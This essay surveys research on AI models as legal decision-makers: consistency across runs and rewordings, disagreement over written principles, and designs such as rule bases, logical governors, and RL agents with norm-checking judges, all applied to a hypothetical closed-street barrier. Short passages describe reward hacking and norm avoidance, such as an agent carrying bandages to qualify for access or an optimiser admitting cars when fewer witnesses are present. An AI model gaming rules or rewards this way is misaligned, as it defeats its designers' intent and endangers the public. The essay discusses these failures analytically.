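In 2025 Posner and Saran gave the same materials to GPT-5, running each version 25 times. GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges had followed it in 52% of their decisions. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the sympathetic party. Other models varied a lot:

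| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Human judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored about the same as the judges because it always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule. It may have always chosen the state where the friends lived, regardless of the law. The two models with perfect scores were the newest in the comparison, though their makers have since released stronger ones.

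A model trained on the original study might have reproduced the answers from its training data. To check for this, Posner and Saran asked the model where the materials came from. It could not identify the source, and more than once it confidently attributed the materials to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had nothing to do with them.

Two hundred runs without an error are strong evidence that GPT-5 rarely errs on this one case. If it erred 1.5% of the time, there would be about a 95% chance of at least one error in 200 runs. But the runs are more like 200 answers from one judge than answers from 200 judges, and they don't show how GPT-5 would do on other cases.

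### Whether the judges were wrong

Ten of the 13 judges in the Wyoming versions followed the law, compared with 22 of the 48 in the South Dakota versions. This might mean rules constrain judges more than standards do. But Wyoming's rule also points to the place of the accident, while South Dakota's standard points to the friends' shared home. Judges who simply thought the place of the accident should count most would have produced the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a rule that pointed to the shared home and a standard that pointed to the place of the accident.

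The judges may also have disliked the cap, which would have cost the injured friend $500,000. Their materials described the injuries in gruesome detail. The law required the cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but they applied it in only 31%. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard. This difference is consistent with a standard giving judges more room to do what they think is just, but the sample is too small to be sure.

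Posner and Saran doubt that all the departures in South Dakota were errors. Under the standard, courts consider where the injury and the careless conduct happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. One judge chose Kansas law partly because the friends had rented the car in Kansas and the injured friend had received treatment there. If the standard allows that reasoning, the only clear departures are the three in Wyoming, and two of those judges used a public policy exception to avoid the cap.

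Other departures were plain mistakes. Of the 26 judges who departed from the law in South Dakota, 14 wrote that the friends lived in different states. The driver had moved after the accident, but the legal question is where they lived when it happened. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions. The judges had little time and no clerks, so they would probably make fewer such mistakes in a real court. The 52% figure therefore reflects both carelessness and legitimate discretion, and a town should not take it as the accuracy of human judges in general.

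### A war-crimes appeal

*Judge AI* repeats an earlier pair of experiments by Spamann and Klöhn, who adapted a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of helping an army that committed war crimes. The issue on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Half of the participants received a precedent that required this proof, which favoured reversing the conviction, and half received one that did not. Participants read about either a remorseful defendant who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal.

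Thirty-one federal judges and 91 law students decided the appeal, and Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o on it 100 times. The table gives the share of convictions that each group upheld:

| Group | Precedent favours upholding | Precedent favours reversing | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |

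GPT-4o and the students responded to precedent and largely ignored the defendant's character, while the judges did the opposite. Legal theory calls the first approach formalist and the second realist. But GPT-4o upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent favoured reversal, so it was a less consistent formalist than the students. It may have learned that appeal courts usually uphold convictions. It also worked from summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment, because the full texts were too long for it.

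None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three of them gave reasons for upholding the conviction and then reversed it, a mistake that GPT-4o never made.

Posner and Saran tried several ways to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it to consider sympathy, it acknowledged the defendant's remorse and dismissed it. When they told it to be a legal realist, it still upheld the conviction and defended the precedent with policy arguments. They also asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, and it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold, whatever the facts. The defendant's character made a measurable difference only when they asked GPT-4o to take the role of a legal scholar and assess the trial court's ruling.

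They then ran 14 further tests, some with other settings for GPT-4o and most with other models. In 12 of these, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro resembled the students only weakly, since its rates differed from theirs by 33 percentage points on average and from the judges' by about 60. Some of the models that could read the full documents did respond to sympathy, though Gemini 2.5 Pro, at one setting, upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often.

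*Judge AI* concludes that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals, since few people think that students judge better than judges. This assumes that experienced judges depart from precedent for good reasons, which the experiment only weakly supports. The judges upheld more convictions when the precedent favoured reversal, which looks more like chance in a small sample than good judgment. It is also hard to see why mocking a tribunal should make someone guilty of aiding war crimes, although a judge might treat remorse as evidence of what the defendant had intended.

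The two experiments are encouraging for rationalists. Given written norms and settled facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the expected answer in the accident case every time, under both the rule and the standard, though this doesn't prove that they reached it by inference.

The judges fit the intuitionist account better. The defendant's character apparently affected their verdicts but never appeared in their written reasons, much as Haidt would expect. A model that learned from written opinions would miss this influence, and Posner and Saran suspect that models have absorbed the official story that judges only apply the law. Defenders of the embodied view might add that the judges in the accident case felt something for the injured woman that GPT-5 could not. But both Llama models in the table also avoided the cap, so a system can learn that tendency from text.

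Neither experiment tests the utilitarian position, because neither assessed which decision would have the best consequences. A utilitarian judge who avoided the cap because full compensation did more good would have been marked wrong.

### Asking again, and in other words

In 2007 the Supreme Court of Virginia removed a judge who had decided a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether language models decide hard cases in a similar way. They took 500 decisions in which a US appeal court had split, usually two judges to one, and had a model condense each into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They then asked each of three models every question 20 times with identical wording, using the settings that should make the answers as repeatable as possible.

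A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers favoured a different party from the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o (November 2024) on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, was tested on 50 questions and was unstable on 14. The models agreed with the court's actual decision about half the time, which is unsurprising for cases that divided the judges.

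GPT-4o followed the law in 90% of its decisions in the accident case, whose designers had built in an answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose their questions because good lawyers disagreed about them. The same model can therefore look dependable or erratic depending on how hard the questions are. The case of the doctor's car is probably harder than the accident case but easier than Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions.

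Changes in a question's wording cause further trouble. American judges often ask what the words of a law or contract mean to ordinary people, and Judge Kevin Newsom has consulted language models about this, including in a case about whether "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by asking 15 models whether 138 invented insurance claims were covered. It worded each question in nine ways that should not have affected a model's judgment, such as changing "yes or no?" to "no or yes?", or asking whether the model disagreed that the person was covered.

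Of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a claim, only nine produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. GPT-4 was the most consistent, reaching the same verdict under at least eight wordings for 68 of the 138 claims. Some wordings would confuse people too, such as a question about whether they disagree that someone is not covered. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, only a third of the combinations produced the same verdict every time.

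The team also had verdicts on the same claims from more than 1,300 people, and GPT-4 came closest to them. With the best prompt wording and a cut-off chosen to fit the human answers, it matched the majority on 83% of the claims. A system that always answered "covered" would have matched it on 61%. In one claim, a sculptor filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked and the paint ruined the walls. The policy covered water damage from an "internal source, such as a burst pipe". Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, while GPT-4's answer strongly favoured coverage.

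These results agree with two other studies that Purushothama and colleagues describe. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 rewordings of each of five legal questions and found that several models were highly sensitive to the wording. Brandon Waldon and co-authors showed that someone could easily steer a model's verdict with small edits to the question. In the street case, a driver who learned which phrases opened the barrier would have an unfair advantage over one who told the truth.

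All these models are old by the standards of 2026, and Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models with little training beyond predicting text, except for GPT-4. No one seems to have published a repeat of either test on models from 2026. Posner and Saran came closest by rewording GPT-5's instructions to say it was taking part in an experiment. GPT-5 again followed the law every time. This suggests that newer models are steadier, but they tried only one rewording of one fairly clear case.

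It is awkward for rationalists when a model gives contradictory answers to the same question, because the same premises ought to produce the same conclusion. A legal expert read pairs of such answers for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had given the arguments different weight from one run to the next. Ross would expect reasonable answers to differ if no procedure ranks competing duties, but he would not accept a random choice as a judgement about the particular case.

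Utilitarians can reply that a program with fixed values would give the same total each time, so the problem is using a language model to do the weighing. Defenders of the embodied view can argue that the effects of wording show the models were responding to sentences rather than to the paint on the walls. That is plausible for the models tested, but later models have improved without having bodies.

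### Rules that models read differently

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from Princeton University, examines disagreement between models about the same rule. In one example, GPT-4 ran a lift during a deadly epidemic under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let humans come to harm. GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to protect them, then later let them out because keeping them there would do more harm. The law's wording had not changed, but its effect depended on what GPT-4 counted as harm.

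The researchers took 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a few rules, including one that replies must show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of the conversations.

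To measure disagreement more finely, the researchers used entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y, and the sum covers every verdict. With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 if all five models agree, about 0.72 if they split four to one and about 0.97 if they split three to two.

The researchers tried two remedies for disagreement between the models, working with small sets of the most disputed rules. The first was to tell every model to read the rule by the same method, chosen from 12 adapted from legal practice. These included reading a rule narrowly, by its wording, or broadly, by its purpose. Without instructions, the models tended towards broad readings, though not for every rule. Giving them all the same method usually reduced disagreement, but for some rules only a few of the methods helped.

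The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model judged 5,000 conversations using each of the 12 methods, and another model revised the wording to make the verdicts agree more. A rule that replies must "minimize long-term risks for humanity" was changed to "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity", and average entropy fell from 0.337 to 0.016. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning.

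Rewriting a rule to make it more consistent can still weaken it. A rule that replies must "discourage and oppose" torture became a rule that they must not "promote or condone" it. The new rule is easier to apply because a reply about gardening complies automatically, but it also requires less. If the town defined "emergency vehicles" by their registration, every model would agree on fining the doctor's driver. The study acknowledges that reducing disagreement does not guarantee that a rule does what its makers wanted.

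The success of rewriting supports rationalists, since it shows that drafters can find and remove some ambiguity before anyone applies a rule. It does not show that they can resolve open texture, because the revisers worked from conversations that had already happened. The results are worse for utilitarians who hope to give a machine a goal and let it work out the rest, because several of the most disputed rules were broad goals, such as minimising threats to humanity.

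The disagreement should worry intuitionists who trust learned judgement, because it shows that models with similar training can learn different readings. Someone who holds the embodied view might say that the models lack the shared practice that lets people follow a rule without interpreting it. The study cannot confirm this, because no human panel judged the same conversations, and people might have disagreed just as much about what benefits humanity.

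### Comparing moral judgements

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots favour the best outcome, as people often assume of machines, or stick to duties. The researchers gave ChatGPT 4 and Claude Sonnet a set of 12 moral dilemmas that 1,675 Iranians had answered in earlier studies. Most of these participants had answered in Persian or in English, their second language.

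Two chatbots said they would not keep money from a lost wallet, lie on a CV or have lunch with a judge to win a case. They also refused to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, as did 64% of the people who answered in Persian or English. When another version of the trolley problem let them flip a switch, push the man or do nothing, both chatbots flipped the switch. Among the human participants, 34% made the same choice, 27% pushed the man and 39% did nothing. Both chatbots said they would take their own son off a ventilator to save five patients, as did about 55% of people.

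The chatbots were stricter than many people about direct harm. On a scale from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral), ChatGPT rated torturing a kidnapper to find abducted children a 1, and Claude rated it a 2. About 32% of the people who answered in Persian, and 42% of those who answered in English, rated it 5 or more.

An obvious weakness of the comparison is that it sets one recorded answer from each chatbot beside a range of answers from hundreds of people. When Barabadi and colleagues tried newer versions, ChatGPT 5 made the same choices as ChatGPT 4 in 82.4% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched version 3.5 in 70.6%. A town that tested one version and installed the next could therefore get noticeably different moral judgements.

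The results suggest that language models are not utilitarian by default. A town that wanted a system to decide by total consequences would have to design it to do so. Rationalists may find the chatbots' refusals in the everyday cases reassuring because they look like applications of firm rules, but one answer per dilemma cannot show which principle, if any, produced it. The chatbots also accepted some indirect harms while rejecting direct ones, as many people do. Intuitionists can take this, like Delphi, as evidence that a system can learn the pattern of human verdicts without being given a rule.

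The torture case is the most interesting one for the embodied view. One explanation of why people judge differently in a second language is that the unfamiliar language dulls their emotions, so they pay more attention to outcomes. If that is right, a chatbot without emotions should give outcomes the most weight. The two chatbots were less willing to accept torture than people answering in either language, probably because companies train chatbots not to endorse violence. A lack of feelings evidently doesn't make a system judge mainly by outcomes if its training discourages that.

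### A test procedure for the street system

These studies suggest a series of tests the town could run before installing a system. The order matters because an early failure makes later results hard to interpret. For example, if the system decides identical cases differently, the town can't tell whether a change of accent caused a different decision. The town should repeat the series whenever the supplier updates the model.

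1. **Repeat the same case.** The town gives the system the doctor's case many times in identical words. Twenty runs are too few. A system that gives the wrong answer 5% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting through them without a slip, but only about a 5% chance of getting through 60. Failure shows that chance decides some cases. The town could take a majority of several runs, but a close split is better treated as a sign that a person should decide.

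2. **Reword the case.** The driver says "I've got a doctor here", "my passenger is a physician" or "she's a GP and he's having a heart attack". The question put to the system should vary too, from "may this car enter?" to "should this car stay out?" Failure shows that the decision depends on phrasing, so drivers could learn what to say and lawyers could shop for a favourable question.

3. **Change facts that should not matter.** The testers alter the driver's name, accent, manner or make of car, one at a time. Failure shows that the system relies on something the law does not allow it to use. The town has to settle in advance which facts are irrelevant. The war-crimes experiment treated remorse as irrelevant, and some judges might reasonably disagree.

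4. **Change facts that should matter.** The patient recovers, an open road turns out to be just as fast, or the doctor is going to a routine blood-pressure check. This stage is essential because a system that fines everyone passes the first three perfectly. Purushothama and colleagues found three models that gave the same verdict on all 138 claims under the simplest wording. The testers should change the law as well as the facts. GPT-4.1 would have failed here, since it chose the same state's law whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Failure shows that the system is not applying the norm, however sensible its decisions look one at a time.

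5. **Add exceptions that nobody foresaw.** People who had no part in building the system write new cases, such as the vet and the police horse or the volunteers with green cards on their dashboards. They should keep these cases private so that they do not end up in training data. They should also include false exceptions, such as a caterer who calls a melting wedding cake an emergency. A system that fines the vet without raising any doubt may be following familiar cases too closely. One that admits the caterer has learned how excuses sound, which was Delphi's weakness. The town can accept some uncertainty at this stage if the system refers the doubtful cases to a person.

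6. **Compare the decisions with several human panels.** Traffic wardens, judges, law students and residents decide the same cases separately, and the residents should include people who drive, people who walk and people who depend on carers. A single panel would hide the problem that Posner and Saran ran into, where matching the students meant differing from the judges. Even the way of asking can change a panel's answer. In the studies that Barabadi and colleagues used, 65% of people who answered in Persian refused the lunch with the judge, compared with 52% in English and 74% in Arabic.

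At the last stage, the town should compare the system's agreement with each panel to the panel members' agreement with one another. If 95% of wardens would admit the neighbour with the defibrillator and the system would not, the system has probably made a mistake. If the wardens split evenly, disagreeing with half of them is not a failure. A system that agrees only with the law students is probably applying the sign too literally for the town's purposes. When wardens and judges consistently decide a kind of case differently, the council should resolve the difference, because more testing of the machine will not.

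## What each position implies for design

Each of the four positions suggests a different way to design a regulatory AI system for the closed street, and each design fails differently.

### One street, several designs

A rationalist would build a rule base. Lawyers and programmers would encode the by-law, the national exemptions and the defence of necessity as defeasible rules. The system would give each driver a decision and a proof listing the rules and facts that led to it, which an appeal panel could check line by line. Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, lists three questions that people can still ask about such a system: whether it considered all the relevant facts and rules, whether the encoding is correct, and whether the reasoning software is reliable. Only the last question is technical. A proof that the doctor's driver must pay can be valid even if the system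 missed a relevant fact or rule, or if the encoding is wrong.

A utilitarian would build an optimiser with a stated objective. Cuéllar and Huq, in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, imagine a pollution standard in the form of a learning algorithm that adjusts its targets as factories and their customers change their behaviour. Many such systems need a cost function, a formula that penalises wrong results. Cuéllar and Huq count this as an advantage, because officials have to state their goals precisely and the public can see the trade-offs. They also warn that designers may specify the reward wrongly, and that the standard may drift as it adapts. If the street system had to minimise reported injuries, it might learn to admit more cars late at night, when fewer witnesses are around to report a collision. Its score would improve while the street became more dangerous.

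An intuitionist would train a system on cases that wardens and judges have decided. The system could learn unwritten exceptions. But Sileno points out that the training cases may not represent the cases it will be used on, and that the grounds for labelling them may have changed. Records from before the volunteers' green cards would have both faults.

Someone who holds the embodied view could build a robot warden or leave the decision to a person who meets the driver. Cuéllar and Huq give a reason for choosing the person, though they don't argue from embodiment. Automated regulation moves human judgement to an earlier stage, where designers decide about categories of people without meeting any particular person. Their example is a tool for placing refugees, whose designers would almost certainly be engineers with little or no direct understanding of the refugee experience. A town that took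 this seriously might use software to fetch the dispatch records and let a warden do the rest.

| Design | Inputs | Main strength | Typical failure | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule base with proofs (rationalist) | Encoded norms and classified facts | Anyone can check each step | It misses an exception that nobody encoded | A valid proof leads to an absurd result |
| Optimiser with a stated objective (utilitarian) | Values, probabilities and measured results | The trade-offs are open to argument | It pursues a badly chosen measure | The score improves while complaints rise |
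| System trained on judged cases (intuitionist) | Past cases and verdicts | It picks up unwritten exceptions | It copies bias and outdated practice | Single decisions look normal, and only a comparison of many reveals the pattern |
| Robot warden (embodied) | What it senses and does in the street | It can look for facts that a fixed camera misses | It misreads people unlike those it has met | Errors cluster around particular groups |
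| Human who meets the parties (embodied) | Conversation and local knowledge | They can ask questions and notice the unexpected | They are tired, biased or inconsistent | Similar drivers get different results from different wardens |

A missing rule is fairly easy to find by reading the proof, whereas a learned bias can stay hidden for years. This is a good reason to combine designs, so that one part can catch another's mistakes.

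### Making a learned system justify its proposals

Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020), in *Reasonable Machines*, propose putting a layer of explicit logic around a learned system. They compare the learned system to fast, intuitive System 1 and the logical layer to slow, deliberate System 2. At the barrier, their design would work like this:

1. The learned system takes in the scene and proposes admitting the doctor.
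2. The logical layer, which they call an "ethico-legal governor", searches the encoded norms for a justification. Public regulators, not the system's makers, would define those norms.
3. If it finds one, such as the defence of necessity, the barrier opens and the driver can read the reason.
4. If it finds none, the governor can stop the action.

The governor does not need to know how the learned system reached its proposal. Benzmüller and Lomfeld argue that society treats people similarly, in that others can ignore what first moved someone to act if that person's conduct and stated reasons meet the shared standards. They also doubt that explaining how a neural network works internally would be enough, because an explanation does not remove a bias or stop an attacker from fooling the network.

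The two-module system that Brożek and colleagues proposed three years later has nearly the same structure, and both designs would let through the ambulance on a social call. The governor may block the neighbour with the defibrillator, even if the learned system correctly proposes letting them through, because the encoded exception mentions only doctors. If the search fails, it would be better to call a warden, since the disagreement suggests that either the learned system or the rule base is wrong.

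Benzmüller and Lomfeld mention two extensions. One replaces the logical layer with a second neural network that produces reasons. They admit that its workings would also be hidden, but think this matters less if its reasons consistently meet the legal and ethical standards. The other trains the learned system on the governor's reasons, so that differences between the layers may gradually disappear. That would make the system run more smoothly, but it could weaken the check, because the learned system may become good at proposing whatever the governor can justify. The layers' outputs would then no longer differ in the cases where a difference was useful.

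The proposal is a research manifesto. It sets out seven modules to build, from a catalogue of legal and moral concepts to empirical studies, and reports no working system.

### Training an agent to follow norms with exceptions

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, goes further and tests a design in simulation. Alcaraz compares a learning agent to Pinocchio, who does whatever brings a reward and needs Jiminy Cricket to advise him. In the design, a "judge" component plays the cricket:

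1. Each interested party, such as a taxi company or the police, gets a software model called an avatar. It holds that party's arguments about when a norm applies.
2. After each action, the judge collects the arguments that fit the situation. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if arguments that stand defeat all its attackers.
3. If the norm still stands and the agent has broken it, the judge reports a violation.
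4. The agent learns two numbers for each action, the reward it can expect and the violations it can expect.
5. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward.

In Alcaraz's example, a self-driving taxi has to collect a customer, and a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis may stop briefly. The police avatar answers that there is a parking place nearby, which defeats the company's argument and restores the ban. The taxi must also keep to a speed limit of 50 km/h. After training, its estimates might be:

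| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h. For each violation, Alcaraz could have subtracted a penalty from the reward, but a large enough reward would have outweighed any penalty. The same problem arose with the coach full of late commuters.

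A strict ordering also caused a problem in the street case, where it kept the doctor out to avoid a tiny risk to pedestrians. Alcaraz offers a version with a tolerance for expected violations. For example, one action has no expected violations and a reward of 10, while another has 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15. With a tolerance of 0.3, the agent considers both and picks the second for its higher reward. An action with one expected violation and a reward of 20 is still excluded.

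The avatars suit the street case well. The ambulance service could argue that urgent medical help overrides the ban, and residents could answer that this exception does not cover routine visits. The parties don't have to agree on a single moral theory, because the judge works with their arguments about each norm. If the arguments leave the question open, a fixed ranking of the parties can break the tie, so whoever sets the ranking has considerable power. Alcaraz also presents an algorithm that extracts exceptions from records of behaviour, so people wouldn't have to write them all by hand, but it can find only the exceptions that people in the records already made.

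The finished agent does not need the avatars, and Alcaraz suggests removing them to protect the parties' private information. Investigators could reconnect them after an accident. Removing them is reasonable for a taxi company with trade secrets but unsuitable for a public authority, because a driver who wanted reasons would have to wait for someone to restore the arguments.

Alcaraz also identifies norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms instead of following them as its designers expected. For example, if any car carrying medical supplies were allowed on the street, a delivery car that learned from rewards might start carrying a box of bandages on every trip. It would violate no norms, so the judge would have nothing to report. People do this too, but a fleet of cars could learn to do it in one training run.

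Alcaraz tested the taxi on a ten-by-ten grid of road, pavement and walls, where the arguments and relevant facts were known in advance. Both would be harder to establish on a real street.

### Norms as limits and values as goals

In Alcaraz's design the agent minimises violations. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, give norms and values separate jobs. Norms mark out a region of acceptable actions, and values determine which action within it is best:

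a\*(s) = the action a with the highest v(s, a), provided that (s, a) is in AR

A system can combine values and norms by choosing, from the acceptable actions, the one that best promotes what people value. A pure utilitarian removes the limit and treats every action as acceptable. A system with norms alone has nothing to maximise and may take any acceptable action. Designers also have to choose a default. A permissive default makes every action acceptable unless a norm forbids it, while a restrictive default makes an action acceptable only if a norm permits or requires it. Under a restrictive default, a kind of vehicle that nobody had thought about would be kept out.

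Sometimes norms from different sources together rule out every possible action. A further function then selects which norm to override, taking into account the values at stake. For instance, it might override a norm only when doing so prevents more than a certain amount of harm.

Whether this helps the doctor depends on how the town has classified the duty to help. If the town has encoded it as a norm, the duty requires the barrier to open and the sign requires it to stay down. The system detects this conflict and can override the sign. If the town has listed saving lives only as a value, keeping the barrier down is the only acceptable action, so the system detects no conflict and keeps the doctor out. Sileno and Zurek warn that the limits may shut out very valuable actions or be incomplete, and that someone has to keep reviewing them, but the street case shows that the system may not indicate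 when a review is needed.

They also explain why a town might want firm limits anyway. A warden can see at once whether a car has entered the street, but the effects of letting it in may appear late and be hard to trace. Rules about conduct are therefore easier to enforce than rules about results. The architecture is a conceptual sketch and does not specify the override procedure that the doctor needs.

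### Building in appeals

Sileno's earlier paper starts from Hildebrandt's criticism that code-driven law merges making, interpreting and applying a norm into one step. Once a programmer has written that only registered ambulances count as emergency vehicles, no one interprets the phrase later. Sileno agrees that current systems often work this way but thinks designers can separate the steps again.

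Sileno proposes treating "normware" as a third level of design beside hardware and software. Normware covers anything in a computer system that regulates behaviour, defines what counts as what, or sets expectations, whether a programmer wrote it or a machine learned it. Software normally controls a machine completely, whereas normware would guide it, and other directives could override that guidance.

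Designers should assume that any part of the system may be wrong and define points at which particular people can intervene. These people would have authority over the machine, as a higher court has over a lower one. Sileno distinguishes an appeal, which challenges one decision, from overruling, which changes how the system decides. In the street case, an appeal would cancel the driver's fine, and overruling would replace the definition of an emergency vehicle.

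Sileno also warns against a single official encoding of the law that everyone must use. Organisations could blame the standard for their mistakes, and any error in it would spread to everyone using it. But if every town encoded the national traffic code for itself, drivers could face different readings of the same law in neighbouring towns. Sileno suggests, as a compromise, that systems share a minimal format for exchanging information while each organisation remains responsible for its own interpretation. The paper is mainly conceptual, so it leaves open who should hold these powers in a particular town and how quickly they must act.

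### Legal alignment

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey research on designing AI systems that operate in accordance with law. They call this field legal alignment and distinguish it from regulating the companies that make AI. It has three branches:

- **Content:** designers use legal rules as a target for the system's behaviour. A system that builds websites, for example, would respect copyright as a human designer must, even if the law does not yet apply to the system itself.
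- **Method:** designers borrow ways of interpreting law, such as following precedent or reading a rule by its purpose, to guide the system when its instructions are unclear.
- **Structure:** designers borrow legal arrangements for managing trust, such as the rules about what an employee may do on an employer's behalf.

The case for using legal content in AI systems rests mainly on legitimacy. Companies write most of the principles that AI systems now follow, with little public involvement. Laws in a democracy ideally come from a process that citizens can see, influence and challenge. If a driver asks a town who chose the rules its system applies, the town can give a better answer by pointing to that process than to a programmer's own judgement. The argument is much weaker for a system that follows the laws of an undemocratic state.

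According to Kolt and colleagues, designers who want a system to follow the law must still choose the jurisdiction, the areas of law, the method of interpretation, the level of assurance and the means of enforcement. In the street case, the method of interpretation matters most because it determines what "emergency vehicle" means. The areas of law also matter because the defence of necessity may lie outside traffic law.

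Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a lower bound that other approaches should complement. This works well for fraud or theft, where conduct the law forbids is clearly unacceptable. It works less well in the doctor's case, where strictly obeying the sign is the worse option. The lower bound has to include the law's own exceptions, and finding those is the hard part. Kolt and colleagues also point out that existing tests mostly measure whether systems can do legal work, not whether they obey the law while doing something else.

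Kolt and colleagues note that agency law, which covers people who act for others, sometimes requires an agent to ask for clarification. A regulatory AI system needs a similar duty, and its designers have to say when it applies.

### When to refer a case to a person

A simple calculation compares the cost of a human review with the errors it would prevent. The system should refer a case if:

(m − h) × C > R

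Here m is the probability that the machine decides the case wrongly, h is the probability that a human reviewer does, C is the cost of an error and R is the cost of a review. Suppose, with invented figures, that h is 5%, C is £2,000 and R is £60. A review pays for itself when it lowers the chance of error by more than 60 / 2,000 = 3 percentage points, so the system should refer any case in which m is above 8%. A £60 review prevents £100 of expected loss when m is 10%, but only £20 when m is 6%.

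The threshold depends heavily on the stakes and on how carefully people review:

| Assumptions | Refer when the machine's chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| As above | 8% |
| An error costs £200 | 35% |
| An error costs £100,000 | 5.06% |
| An error costs £2,000, but reviewers approve the machine's answer unread half the time | 11% |

In the last row, hurried reviewers prevent only half as many errors, but each review still costs £60, so by this calculation fewer reviews are worth paying for. A town should improve the reviewing before it cuts the number of reviews.

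Missed exceptions make m very hard to estimate. Suppose the system decides 1,000 cases and is wrong in 1% of the 980 ordinary ones and 60% of the 20 exceptional ones. It makes about 22 errors, an average of 2.2%. A town that used this average would refer nothing, even though referring the 20 exceptional cases would cost £1,200 and prevent about 11 errors worth £22,000.

The town therefore needs an estimate for each case, but a system that misses an exception also has no basis for flagging its answer as doubtful, as happened with the street program and the doctor's car.

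Errors are also difficult to count afterwards. Suppose that 8 of the 12 errors in exceptional cases penalised drivers who deserved an exemption, and the other 4 let through drivers who were abusing one. If a quarter of the wrongly penalised drivers appeal, the town hears about only 2 of the 12 errors, because nobody appeals against being let through.

If the town reviewed 200 cases at random, whatever the system's confidence, it would spend £12,000 and see only about four exceptional cases, too few to give a reliable error rate. Testers can get a better estimate for a kind of exception that they can describe in advance. If the system correctly decides all 36 of a varied set of examples of that kind, the town can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below 8%, as long as the examples resemble real cases. This doesn't help with the vet and the police horse, because nobody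 would have listed that kind of case before it happened.

With a combined design, the town could also refer every case in which the learned system and the rule base disagree, however confident each is. This would probably catch the doctor and the neighbour with the defibrillator, but not the ambulance on a social call, which both systems would admit.

A referral also takes time. Sileno observes that when a system has both a duty to act and a ban on acting, doing nothing is not neutral, because it obeys the ban. Keeping the barrier down while a warden reads the file therefore amounts to a temporary decision against the doctor. If a medical emergency is plausible, the barrier should open at once, and the town should refer the question of a fine afterwards.

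The calculation includes only accuracy and cost. If the machine made fewer errors than the reviewers, the calculation would never justify a review. Someone who thinks that only an accountable person may penalise a driver would reject that result, and the judiciary of England and Wales appears to take a similar view of its own work.

### How courts use AI now

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued on 9 October 2026, allows AI to support judicial decisions but not replace them. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not decide a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the requirement that the responsible judge, who remains fully accountable, review, verify and approve every AI output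 used in judicial work.

In the calculation's terms, this policy refers every case to a person. High stakes partly explain the policy, since an error that costs £100,000 justifies a review even when the machine is only slightly worse than a person. But the policy would also require a review when the machine was better than a person, and only the argument from accountability can justify that.

The policy still leaves many tasks to AI. Pilots have covered summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies and document analysis, and have tested how much human checking the outputs need. Measurements of that checking would help to set R in the calculation. Even these tasks can affect a result. A chronology that left out the surgery's telephone call could settle the doctor's appeal before the judge began to reason. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (May 2026)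 predicts that AI will enter every aspect of the work of lawyers and judges, so the boundary between support and decision will probably need frequent attention.

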